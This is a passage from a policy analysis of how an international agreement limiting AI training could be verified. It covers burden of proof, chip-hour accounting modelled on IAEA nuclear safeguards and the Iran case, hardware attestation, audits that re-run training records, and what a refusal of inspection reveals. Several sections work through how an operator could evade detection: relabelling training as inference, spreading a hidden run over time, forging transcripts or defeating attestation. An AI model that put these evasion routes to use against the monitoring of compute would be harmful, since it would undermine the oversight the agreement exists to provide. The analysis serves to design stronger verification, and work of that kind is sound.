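The burden of proof matters most when the standard of proof is high. In an earlier example, an alarm left a 47% chance of a violation. On a balance of probabilities, the host state would win whichever side had the burden, because innocence was slightly more likely. If the standard were 90%, neither side could prove its case, so whichever side had the burden would lose. The same is true of any probability between 10% and 90%. Drafters who shift the burden therefore also need to decide how convincing the state's answer must be.

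### Declarations that expose anomalies

MIRI's draft requires three kinds of report. A state must update its register of chip clusters every 90 days, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the revised draft by Scher and colleagues also requires approval for the move. Finally, the state must report training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, along with any later changes to the procedure.

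These reports would help inspectors notice missing chips, extra chips or new connections. If Facility F had registered only slow links between its servers, a fast network joining all of them would be an anomaly. But the register does not cover what the chips do. Facility F could finish about 30 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP between two updates, and an operator planning a secret run would not report it. The draft mentions declarations of workloads only as one method the inspecting agency may use.

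Nuclear accounting suggests a way to fill the gap. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), an operator starts with a measured stock of nuclear material, adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves. Any difference between the result and the stock present is called "material unaccounted for".

An AI agreement could do the same with chip-hours. Facility F's 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. The operator would list every job, the chips it used, its start and end times, the type of work and the number format. For training jobs, it would add the model and an estimate of the FLOP used. It would also list idle and broken chips, so the entries should add up to 240,000 chip-hours.

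Suppose inspectors can account for only 239,000 of the 240,000 chip-hours available in a day. At 40% of peak speed, the missing 1,000 chip-hours would allow about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the same gap recurred every day, a hidden run could pass the reporting limit in a week, the limit for post-training in 70 days and the main limit in just under two years. Inspectors could use such figures to decide how large a gap to tolerate. They would have to add up the gaps over time, since a gap that is harmless on one day could conceal a prohibited run over a quarter.

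An operator could still make its account of chip use add up by labelling training as inference or idle time. But inspectors can check those labels, because idle chips should draw little power and chips serving customers should not be exchanging parameter updates. Without a declaration, inspectors would have no claim to compare an odd reading with.

### Errors, omissions and falsehoods

A facility that reports thousands of jobs a day will make mistakes. INFCIRC/153 allows for mistakes in nuclear reporting by letting states correct their reports later. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) distinguishes discrepancies, which are inconsistencies the state and the agency can readily resolve, from anomalies, which could indicate a diversion of nuclear material to weapons or prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion.

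An AI agreement could classify errors by their effect and by what the operator or the state knew. A clerical error is a wrong entry, such as a mistyped serial number, that leaves no doubt about whether any limit was met once it is corrected. A material omission is one that leaves out enough chips or computation to affect whether a limit was met, regardless of the reason. A falsehood is an entry the operator or the state knew was untrue.

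Suppose Facility F's operator mistakenly records 700 chip-hours of fine-tuning as inference. That is about 10²¹ FLOP, well below the reporting limit, so the operator should only have to correct the entry. If 70,000 chip-hours are missing, someone could have used them for a run of 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training. The state should then have to explain the gap even if nobody lied.

The accuser should have to prove that a state lied, for example with a second set of logs or an instruction to relabel jobs. A pattern of errors can also be evidence. If honest mistakes were equally likely to overstate and understate the chip-hours declared, ten mistakes would all understate them by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

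In nuclear safeguards, Carlson writes, a state's failure to declare creates a starting presumption that it may be hiding a diversion, so the state has to satisfy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it is not. South Korea (2004) and Egypt (2005–08) had both failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The IAEA's Board of Governors considered the breaches very serious but made no finding of noncompliance. According to Carlson, both cases involved problems such as poor training and regulators who lacked independence. He expects the Board to treat an undeclared enrichment plant differently, because diversion would be the most likely explanation. It would be similarly hard to attribute an unregistered site with 10,000 AI chips to poor training.

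### Acting without proof of a violation

Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA's Board report a state to the UN Security Council without proving diversion. The Board need only find that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Before reporting the state, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

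Carlson traces this wording to the committee that negotiated INFCIRC/153. Its members doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion, since they were more likely to find signs of weapons work than a weapon. The document also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to show what the state intended to do with missing material.

This partly shifts the burden of proof to the state. If the evidence on diversion is even, the agency cannot rule diversion out, and the Board may report the state. But reporting the state is not the same as finding that it diverted anything. Carlson argues that the Board cannot find diversion merely because it does not know the purpose of an activity. The Board needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, and it must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation from the state.

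The opportunity to reassure the Board protects the state, but a state that fails to use it gives the Board another reason to act. The state also has little recourse after a finding. INFCIRC/153 sends most unresolved disputes about a safeguards agreement to arbitration, but not disputes about findings under paragraph 19.

A similar rule could let the body report that it could not verify that Facility F had done no prohibited training. That would tell other governments about the uncertainty without declaring the host state guilty. They might still treat the report as a conviction, so the body would need to explain in its published decision how this finding differs from a finding of guilt.

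### Iran's undeclared sites

The IAEA's investigation of Iran shows how a duty to explain and paragraph 19 work together. According to UN News (2025), inspectors found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three sites Iran had not declared. They also investigated a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian. Such particles indicate that processed uranium or contaminated equipment was once at a site, but they do not show where it went.

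INFCIRC/153 requires a state to clarify its reports on request. It also allows special inspections if the IAEA considers the state's explanations inadequate. From 2019, the IAEA repeatedly asked Iran to account for the particles and for the missing material or equipment. Iran maintained that it had declared everything it was required to. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the IAEA's Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate.

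In November 2024, the Board also asked for a full assessment of the case, which became the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes the IAEA's complaint about "inaccurate and sometimes contradictory explanations". The institute also notes that the IAEA no longer considered the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan outstanding, but did not consider them resolved.

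The assessment concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The agency could not determine whether the uranium from the undeclared sites had been used up, mixed with declared material or kept outside safeguards. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises that the agency found no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared programme of that kind.

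The Board voted on 12 June 2025. UN Geneva (2025) gives the result as 19 in favour, three against and 11 abstentions. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains two separate findings on Iran's safeguards agreement:

- Iran's failures to cooperate fully and on time since 2019 constituted noncompliance.
- The agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion.

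The first finding enforces the duty to explain, and the Board could make it without knowing what happened to the uranium. The second applies paragraph 19. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material to weapons. It called on Iran to give "technically credible explanations" for the particles at the two unresolved sites, disclose the current location of the material or equipment, and provide access to documents and places. It postponed deciding when to report to the Security Council.

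Iran's Permanent Mission had already argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of diversion confirmed that Iran's programme was peaceful. That doesn't answer a complaint that Iran had failed to account for the particles, though it would be a strong reply to a charge of diversion.

### What followed the resolution

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. UN Geneva's report on the vote already mentions an impending Israeli attack, so the order of events does not show that the resolution caused the attack. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of a later IAEA report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. According to this text, the agency stopped verification when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for safety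 reasons.

Iran and the agency agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that Iran cancelled the agreement after another Board resolution in November. In June 2026, the Board found that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance and repeated that the agency could not rule out diversion. The vote was 21 to three, with ten abstentions (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Later that year, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

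The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran had not provided information about its declared material and facilities, or access to them, since the war, although inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat.

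In 2025, the Board was mainly concerned with old, undeclared work that Iran had not explained. By 2026, inspectors had also lost track of uranium that Iran had declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium, and the words "not able to verify" had come to refer to this problem. Iran's ambassador argued that blaming his country for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV.

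His argument is reasonable for the first weeks, when the agency itself withdrew because of the attacks. It is weaker for the following year, when Iran could have supplied at least some information, although a state under threat may fear that an inventory would help an attacker choose targets. A fair rule would require establishing who caused the gap in verification before holding it against the accused state.

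The case also shows the limits of a duty to explain. Six years of questions gave the Board enough evidence to find a failure to cooperate, but the agency still did not know where the uranium was.

### Presumptions in trade and AI law

World Trade Organization (WTO) panels shift the duty to respond without shifting the final burden of proof. In a 1997 appeal over US limits on woollen shirts and blouses from India, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the party making a claim must first make a prima facie case, which creates a presumption that the other side has to rebut. In a 1999 dispute over a US trade law, a panel said that if the evidence remained evenly balanced, it would decide for the defending party.

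At Facility F, a meter alarm and a gap in the chip-hour account might together amount to a prima facie case. The host state would then lose if it stayed silent, but would win if it produced records of a batch job that explained the readings as well as prohibited training would. This approach gives the state a strong reason to answer without penalizing it for doubt that remains after a good answer.

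The EU's AI Act uses a stronger presumption. A general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission rejects the argument.

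This presumption is easier to accept because the developer is in a good position to know how much computation it used, and because the classification brings extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, and is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Commission's power to fine these developers dates only from August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice to show how hard the presumption is to rebut.

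An AI agreement could combine the two approaches. It could presume that any job is training if it synchronizes many chips for more than 70,000 chip-hours in total, enough for 10²³ FLOP. The operator could rebut the presumption with records of the actual work. MIRI's draft also includes a presumption, about a developer's aim, but allows no rebuttal.

### The power-off rule

The most demanding rule in the draft applies even if nobody suspects a violation. Under Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, AI hardware must be powered off if the agency decides that "current verification methods" cannot provide sufficient assurance against prohibited use. Inspectors must then keep checking that it stays off. A state can therefore lose the use of its hardware because of uncertainty alone, even when that uncertainty comes from weaknesses in the inspectors' tools.

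The article does not define "sufficient assurance". Suppose the agency requires the chance of a violation to be below 1%. If 1 site in 10 is in violation, the chance is still 1.4% after a day without an alarm from the facility meter, and Facility F would have to shut down. If 1 site in 1,000 is in violation, the chance is about 0.01%, and Facility F could continue with no change in its operator's conduct.

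The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, since nobody has published a detection rate for it. A strict agency could conclude that it had no adequate way to rule out such training at any facility that serves language models. The rule would then shut down much of the permitted use of AI until better methods existed.

Supporters of the rule can reply that powering off chips is reversible and does not imply guilt. A regulator can likewise ground an aircraft until its owner shows that it is safe. If verification fails while the chips keep running, other states bear the risk of a secret training run, although the operator is better able to reduce the uncertainty. The rule also gives companies a reason to build data centres that inspectors can verify.

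This comparison works best if the agency applies the same requirements to every site doing similar work and publishes them before companies buy their chips. It is weaker if the agency can decide after an alarm that its methods are inadequate at one site. Facility F, whose chips would have cost more than $300 million at 2025 prices, could then sit idle with no restart date even if its operator had followed every rule.

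The agency could slow the chips or restrict the links between them instead, but Article VII does not require it to try these milder measures first. Unlike paragraph 19, the article also does not guarantee the state a chance to provide reassurance. Drafters could add both requirements and also require the agency to specify what evidence would allow the chips to restart.

### When is it fair to shift the burden?

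The main argument for shifting the burden is that the operator controls the evidence. It can easily log jobs as they run, but inspectors may be unable to reconstruct them later. If the accuser had to prove everything, an operator could benefit from keeping poor records. The state also knows whom to question and can compel companies on its territory to answer.

But an innocent state may be asked to prove a negative. To show that no prohibited training took place at Facility F over a year, it would have to account for nearly 88 million chip-hours. Old records may no longer exist, as Iraq discovered when it had to document weapons it said it had destroyed. Some records that could clear the state would expose commercial or military secrets, and a rival could make accusations simply to obtain those secrets.

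These objections are weaker if the agreement specifies in advance which records operators must keep and for how long. INFCIRC/153 requires states to keep nuclear records for at least five years. A state would have little reason to complain about having to explain why a required log is missing, but much more reason to complain if inspectors asked for records it was never required to keep.

The accuser should also have to identify a specific anomaly. No operator could prove that a facility has never trained a model, but an operator could explain a regular beat between 02:00 and 09:00 on 3 March using the logs for those seven hours. The agency's question about uranium particles at Turquzabad was specific in this sense, although it concerned a programme that had ended well over a decade before the agency began asking.

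The state must also have a feasible way to answer. If the beat came from a customer's evaluation job, the operator could show inspectors the order and the job log, and the inspectors could rerun part of the job to see whether it produced the same beat. INFCIRC/153 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs and lets it examine sensitive design information on the state's premises. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors read Facility F's logs on site, with customers' names removed. Signed records from the chips might further reduce how much the operator needs to disclose, if inspectors could trust the hardware.

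Inspectors should judge an explanation by whether it fits the measurements and whether they can check it. For instance, an operator's claim to have discarded the results of its training fits the power readings, but inspectors cannot use those readings to check it. If inspectors reject an explanation, they should say why, so that the state can correct a misunderstanding or supply a missing record.

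The consequences of failing to explain a specific anomaly should also be limited. The body could reasonably order closer monitoring or a temporary restriction on the chips. The case for sanctions is weaker, and an unanswered question should never be enough to justify force. To justify either, the accuser should still have to prove that prohibited training took place.

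## What can attested hardware and training records prove?

The host state's best answer to an alarm at Facility F would be the operator's own logs, but a dishonest operator could have invented them. Attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, its software or the work it has done, could make the logs more credible. Before relying on such a record, inspectors need to know whether it is authentic (it came from the chip named in it), accurate (the chip did the recorded work) and complete (no work is missing).

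Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design on which much of the later work builds. It connects a chip to a verdict through six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows if sound | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A registered chip signed the record | Whether the state has other chips |
| Software check | The chip started with approved control software | Which jobs the operator then ran |
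| Signed log | Nobody has altered the entries | Whether every job has an entry |
| Weight snapshot | These parameters were in the chip's memory at that moment | How they got their values |
| Training transcript | How the operator says the model was trained | Whether that account is true |
| Re-run of selected segments | The account reproduces the saved results in those segments | The other segments, and any work outside the transcript |

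### From chip to transcript

Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that NVIDIA already builds such keys into the H100 during manufacture, and that the chip checks the signature on its firmware (its built-in control software) when it starts. These features exist to protect cloud customers. According to the same paper, they need more research before they could withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

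In Shavit's design, the firmware pauses the chip at random moments and copies the model parameters (weights) in its memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. The chip stores the hash where the operator cannot change it. When inspectors later ask for the copy, they can check it against the hash to detect any substitution.

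One chip usually holds only part of a large model, but even that part contains millions of values, which are extremely unlikely to match those from another run. Inference leaves parameters unchanged, so every snapshot at Facility F should match part of a model the operator has declared. If one didn't, the operator would have to supply a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, its data in order, and a series of checkpoints (full copies of the parameters saved during training). Operators would need to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a snapshot alone is not enough to determine how much training came before it.

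Inspectors test a transcript by loading one checkpoint, training it on the recorded data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Shavit proposes doing this on a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the host state controls everything that leaves the building. The inspectors might receive only a "pass" or "fail", which would keep the operator's model and data secret.

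Inspectors would also examine some chips in person to check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering. Shavit provides a formula for how many chips they would need to examine, assuming that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At Facility F, a run that had reached MIRI's limit could double the permitted computation in a year using only about 80 chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips that year for a 90% chance of catching it. A run on all 10,000 chips would be harder to stop, because it would double the limit in only 2.9 days, but much easier to catch. About a quarter of the chips would take a snapshot in that time, so examining eight of them would give the same 90% chance.

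### What a re-run can catch

Re-running a whole month's work would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would re-run a random sample. If they select each segment with probability q, and n segments are false, the chance of selecting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With a 5% sample and 60 false segments, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Suppose the operator divides a month of work at Facility F into 70-minute segments, and 60 of them conceal a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Re-running a random 5% of the segments would give a 95% chance of checking at least one of those 60, and would keep about 500 chips busy for a month. If the segments were a tenth as long, 600 would conceal the run, and a 0.5% sample would give the same chance with only about 50 chips. For training, however, the operator would have to save ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take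 up terabytes.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same formula to hashed records of a data centre's traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. This is encouraging for very large sites, where inspectors could check only a tiny share of the traffic.

If the operator needed to falsify only one segment, however, a 5% sample would miss it 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment. The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 60 false segments would fall from 95% to 78%.

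A successful re-run shows that the declared work produces the declared result. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must also rule out a false transcript that would produce the same result. One safeguard is to make the operator start from verifiably random parameters. Another is to have the chip log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, when the operator cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. The second safeguard does not suit reinforcement learning, because much of its data does not exist in advance. Reinforcement learning, the type of training most easily confused with inference, is therefore also one of the hardest to check from records.

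Researchers have published attacks that break some attestation systems and some schemes for proving how a model was trained. Shavit writes that there may be "a long way to go" before checks on training transcripts are both efficient and hard to fool. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that an operator would have to submit its transcript without knowing which tests it must pass.

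Accurate records can also fail a check. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic make repeated training runs diverge, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training done by someone else, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training optimised for speed. Suppose 1% of accurate segments fell outside the permitted range. A 5% sample of Facility F's month would contain about 31 segments, and an innocent operator would have a 27% chance of at least one failure. Inspectors should therefore repeat a failed segment and test its neighbours before treating it as a false record.

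Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found a way to produce detailed records with much less computation. Their system adds an entry for every update to the model, with fingerprints of the data and of the parameters before and after the update. Each entry is tied to the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The system also replays randomly chosen updates. For a model with about two billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. By comparison, they cite a method based on full cryptographic proofs that takes nearly a second per update for a model with only ten million parameters.

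Liu and Sharma designed their system to support claims in research papers, for example that nobody trained a model on the test questions. They assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter a protected program running on the trainer's own machine. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but an intelligence service could put far more effort into breaking the protection. The record also covers only one model, so it could prove exactly how Facility F's operator had trained a small, permitted model without revealing that other servers there had trained a prohibited one.

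Re-runs also produce evidence late. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, classifies audits of declared runs as a way to catch false declarations after the fact. Four of the proposals include cryptographic proof of training, and seven include on-site inspectors. Re-runs could help a body decide whether a violation took place, but inspectors would need faster evidence to interrupt a three-day run.

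### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors who sample declared work will not find a job that has no record. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a certificate is authentic and whether the set of certificates is complete. Each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so that deleting one would leave a visible gap. Inspectors could also audit the facility's account of its chip-hours, a method called compute accounting. An operator would use this method to argue, as Scher and Thiergart put it, that there are not enough unverified chip-hours left for a violation.

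A list of jobs can add up to the right number of chip-hours even if the operator has exaggerated how long they took. Inspectors therefore have to estimate how much time the jobs needed. This is difficult because utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work, ranges from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues describe three methods:

- Inspectors calculate how many chip-hours the declared jobs would take at good efficiency and compare this with the hours the chips were running.
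- They estimate the number of operations from power and other measurements, then compare it with the number the jobs required.
- They check whether the power or traffic pattern in each period matches a declared job.

The first method can make an honest operator look guilty. Suppose Facility F runs at 40% utilisation, but inspectors assume that a competent operator would reach 50%. The declared jobs would then appear to account for only 80% of the chip-hours. The missing 20% would be enough for two prohibited runs, even though the operator was only inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic estimates and helping operators to improve their efficiency. The second method depends on power readings, which give only a rough limit on the number of operations. It also has to allow for calculations that chips repeat during training to save memory. The third method needs trustworthy reference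 recordings for every kind of job.

All three methods leave some measurement error, so inspectors face the same problem as in nuclear accounting, where they must judge whether "material unaccounted for" is more than measurement error could explain. At 40% utilisation, Facility F performs about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 30-day month, so a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave a gap of roughly 10%. Suppose the estimate of the gap has a standard error of 5% of the month's total, and inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate. They would have to ignore any estimated gap below about 8.2%, and would detect the hidden run about 62% of the time.

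The detection rate depends heavily on the size of the site:

| Site | Share of a month's computation in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Detected with 5% error | Detected with 3% error | Detected with 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 chips (Facility F) | 9.7% | 62% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 chips | 0.97% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

At 100,000 chips, accounting with a 5% error is barely better than chance, since inspectors would flag 5% of innocent months anyway. They would need an error of about 0.3% to detect 95% of such runs. Inspectors face the same problem at large nuclear plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it with a 1% error, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as significant for one bomb.

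An operator could also spread a run over time. If Facility F's operator spread 10²⁴ FLOP evenly over a year, the gap would be only 0.8% of each month's total. Inspectors who added up the 12 monthly accounts would detect the run about 14% of the time if the errors were independent, but only 7% of the time if the same error recurred every month, perhaps because they had misjudged the chips' efficiency.

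Computation is harder to account for than plutonium in one respect. Inspectors who doubt a nuclear account can measure the remaining material again, but no one can recount the operations a chip performed last month. Inspectors of computation have only the readings and records from that time, so they need to agree on the measurements before a dispute begins.

Scher and Thiergart suggest skipping the detailed accounting for some chips if inspectors can show that those chips could not have taken part in a large run, for example because their links to other chips are too slow. If this were true of 6,000 of Facility F's chips, a prohibited run would take up about 24% of the computation by the other 4,000. With the same 5% error, inspectors would detect it more than 99.9% of the time. At a site with 100,000 chips, excluding 90,000 would raise the chance of detection from 7% to 62%. Each group of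 excluded chips would have to be too small to complete a prohibited run by itself in the period.

### Chips outside the records

Even perfect logs from every declared chip would not show whether a state had undeclared ones. Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its current owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so inspectors could count new chips at the source. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the proposal requires. Shavit also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

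Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the part where detection is least likely. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false record at Facility F but only a 30% chance of finding a secret site, a rational violator would use the secret site. More re-runs at Facility F would do little to deter the state, and the money would be better spent tracking chips.

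### Who made the keys?

A signature is only as trustworthy as the people who made the key and the chip that protects it. If Facility F were in China and used NVIDIA chips, China would have to prove its innocence with keys from an American company. It might fear that someone with access to them could forge an incriminating record. If the facility were in the United States, Chinese inspectors might suspect the company of helping the operator hide a training run.

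Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the manufacturer's usual authority to approve firmware to the inspectors. To check the hardware itself, engineers could take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the disclosed design. This would be slow and expensive and could expose trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey of methods for verifying chip design and manufacture, which concluded that no single method was sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

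If the security features turned out flawed, the owners might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that new on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough. It argues that an agreement could accept tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves visible traces, because nuclear inspectors also work to that standard. Inspectors would still have to visit often enough to find the traces.

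Separate monitoring devices could avoid some of these problems. The gateway device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would hash all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. Passive optical splitters would copy the light in the cables, so the host state could check that the inspectors receive only hashes. Neither side would have to trust a processor the other supplied. Because the hashes are made as the traffic passes, the operator must later produce data that matches the original traffic. The device would make it harder to remove a finished model secretly, but it would not directly detect a training run whose results stayed inside the data centre.

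A record should carry more weight if both sides have tested the system that produced it. Baker and colleagues report that hardware companies rarely invite leading security researchers to attack their products. They recommend starting with pilot projects, then having expert teams, possibly including intelligence agencies, attack the hardware before mass production begins. Once both sides had tested and accepted the chips, the accused state would have less excuse for dismissing an incriminating record as a hardware fault, and the accuser would need a specific reason to reject a record that cleared the state. However, an intelligence agency that found a weakness during testing might keep it secret for its own use.

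### When attestation fails

A failed attestation means a chip did not produce a valid signed statement when it should have. Somebody may have tampered with the chip, but a faulty part, an expired certificate or a failed software update could have the same effect. The value of a failed attestation as evidence depends on how often chips fail without tampering, so inspectors would need to measure that rate at permitted sites before using failures as evidence under the agreement.

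Suppose 1 in 1,000 compliant chips fails its check on any given day. Facility F would average ten failures a day, so a single failure would be almost no evidence of a violation. If failures were independent, a day with more than 20 would occur by chance only about once in 600 days. But failures often have a shared cause. A bad update could disable attestation on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors should check the maintenance records before drawing conclusions from the number of failures.

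Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of failures. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days needs about 970 chips. If roughly that many connected chips failed every check for a month while drawing full power, ordinary faults would be unlikely to explain it. Tampering would be much less likely if the failures moved randomly around the building and the affected chips were idle. A state should be able to repair or replace a failed chip without this counting as an admission.

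### Should valid records clear a state?

Suppose the facility meter's alarm has raised the chance of a violation at Facility F to 47%. Inspectors then re-run a sample of the declared work and find nothing wrong. If an innocent site passes this test 95% of the time and a violator passes 5% of the time, the chance of a violation falls to about 4%, so good records can greatly reduce suspicion of an innocent state.

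That calculation assumes that the state cannot forge the evidence. If a violator had a 20% chance of defeating the attestation system and passing every re-run, its overall chance of passing would be 24%, and the chance of a violation after a pass would be about 18%. Re-running every segment would reduce this only to about 15%. When forgery is the main source of doubt, improving hardware security therefore reduces the risk of a missed violation more than checking a larger sample does.

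A rebuttable presumption that valid records show compliance would be a reasonable compromise. Operators would have a reason to pay for attestation, because valid records could settle a case, but a government that secretly broke the system would not gain complete immunity. Records that passed the agreed tests would clear Facility F for the period they cover, unless the accuser produced independent evidence of tampering, unaccounted computation or missing chips. The presumption would not extend to other sites or to exempt chips.

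It should also apply only where the records could have revealed the alleged violation. If the accuser alleged a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with 100,000 chips, an account with a 5% error would miss it 93% of the time, so an account showing no violation would be very weak evidence that the state had complied. Scher and colleagues expect that reasonable assurance would probably require combining cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person inspectors. Where these sources depend on different hardware and people, a state would have to defeat all of them to be wrongly cleared.

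## What may be inferred from refusal, obstruction or missing records?

Good records can help clear Facility F only if inspectors can see them. If the host state refuses to show them, an accuser can claim that the refusal breaks the state's duty to cooperate and, separately, that the state refused because the facility had hosted prohibited training.

An accuser can prove that a party breached its duty to give access without proving that it carried out prohibited training. The accuser has to show that the agreement required access, that inspectors made a valid request, and that the deadline passed without access. The IAEA's 2025 finding that Iran had failed to cooperate is an example of a finding about access or cooperation. Concluding from a refusal that prohibited training took place requires an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party drawn from its failure to provide evidence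 it controls.

MIRI's draft makes refusal a breach but does not specify what refusal proves. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors. Instead of openly refusing the inspection, the inspected state could therefore obstruct it by rejecting every proposed inspector. Under the draft, the agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, but this would solve the problem only if states had to approve enough people in advance.

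The Executive Council can respond to any violation with the same measures, so a state could face consequences as severe for a refusal as for a secret training run. The draft's rule for declared training is more careful. If a developer doesn't give the agency enough access to its data, the agency may deny permission for the run without having to infer what the data would have shown.

### How much does a refusal reveal?

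Suppose the counters inside Facility F's chips have raised one alarm, which leaves a 3.1% chance of a violation. Inspectors ask for all job logs, including customers' names, and the operator refuses. If a guilty operator would refuse 80% of the time, and an innocent one with secrets to protect would refuse 40% of the time, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the chance of a violation to about 6%.

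The inspectors then offer a less intrusive check. They will read only the logs for the period of the alarm, on the premises and without customers' names, and rerun one job. If guilty operators still refuse 80% of the time but innocent ones only 5%, guilty operators are 16 times as likely to refuse, and a refusal raises the chance of guilt to about 34%. Refusal is now informative because the offer removes most of the innocent reasons for it. Even before the inspectors read any logs, acceptance lowers the chance of guilt to 0.7%.

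| Chance before the refusal | After refusing full access | After refusing the limited check |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (chip counters' alarm) | 6% | 34% |
| 47% (facility meter's alarm) | 64% | 93% |

If the operator refuses both requests, the body should not multiply the two ratios, which would give 51% in the first row. An operator who won't accept the limited check would almost certainly refuse full access, so the earlier refusal of full access adds very little evidence.

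The limited check must also be strict enough to give guilty operators a reason to refuse it. If only 20% of them refused, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation to only 11%, and acceptance would lower it only to 2.6%.

All these refusal rates are guesses, but inspectors could measure the rate for innocent operators by offering the same check to randomly chosen sites, nearly all of which would be innocent because violations are presumably rare. If 10 out of 200 refused, the best estimate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. The 34% in the table would become 52% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one. The sampled sites would also have to resemble the accused one. If a military data centre turns away all foreign inspectors on principle, another refusal reveals almost nothing about whether it is in breach.

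The 93% in the table is above the 90% threshold in the earlier example of an armed strike. But if 20% of innocent operators refused the limited check, the figure would be 78%. The estimate is a poor basis for an irreversible response because it depends so heavily on a guess about operators' motives.

### What courts have required

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors were killed. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice (1949) considered three explanations of Albania's involvement. Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself. Britain also argued that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help, relying mainly on an officer who said he had seen ships being loaded with mines in a Yugoslav port. The Court found this evidence insufficient for such a serious charge. The remaining argument was that Albania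 must at least have known about the mines.

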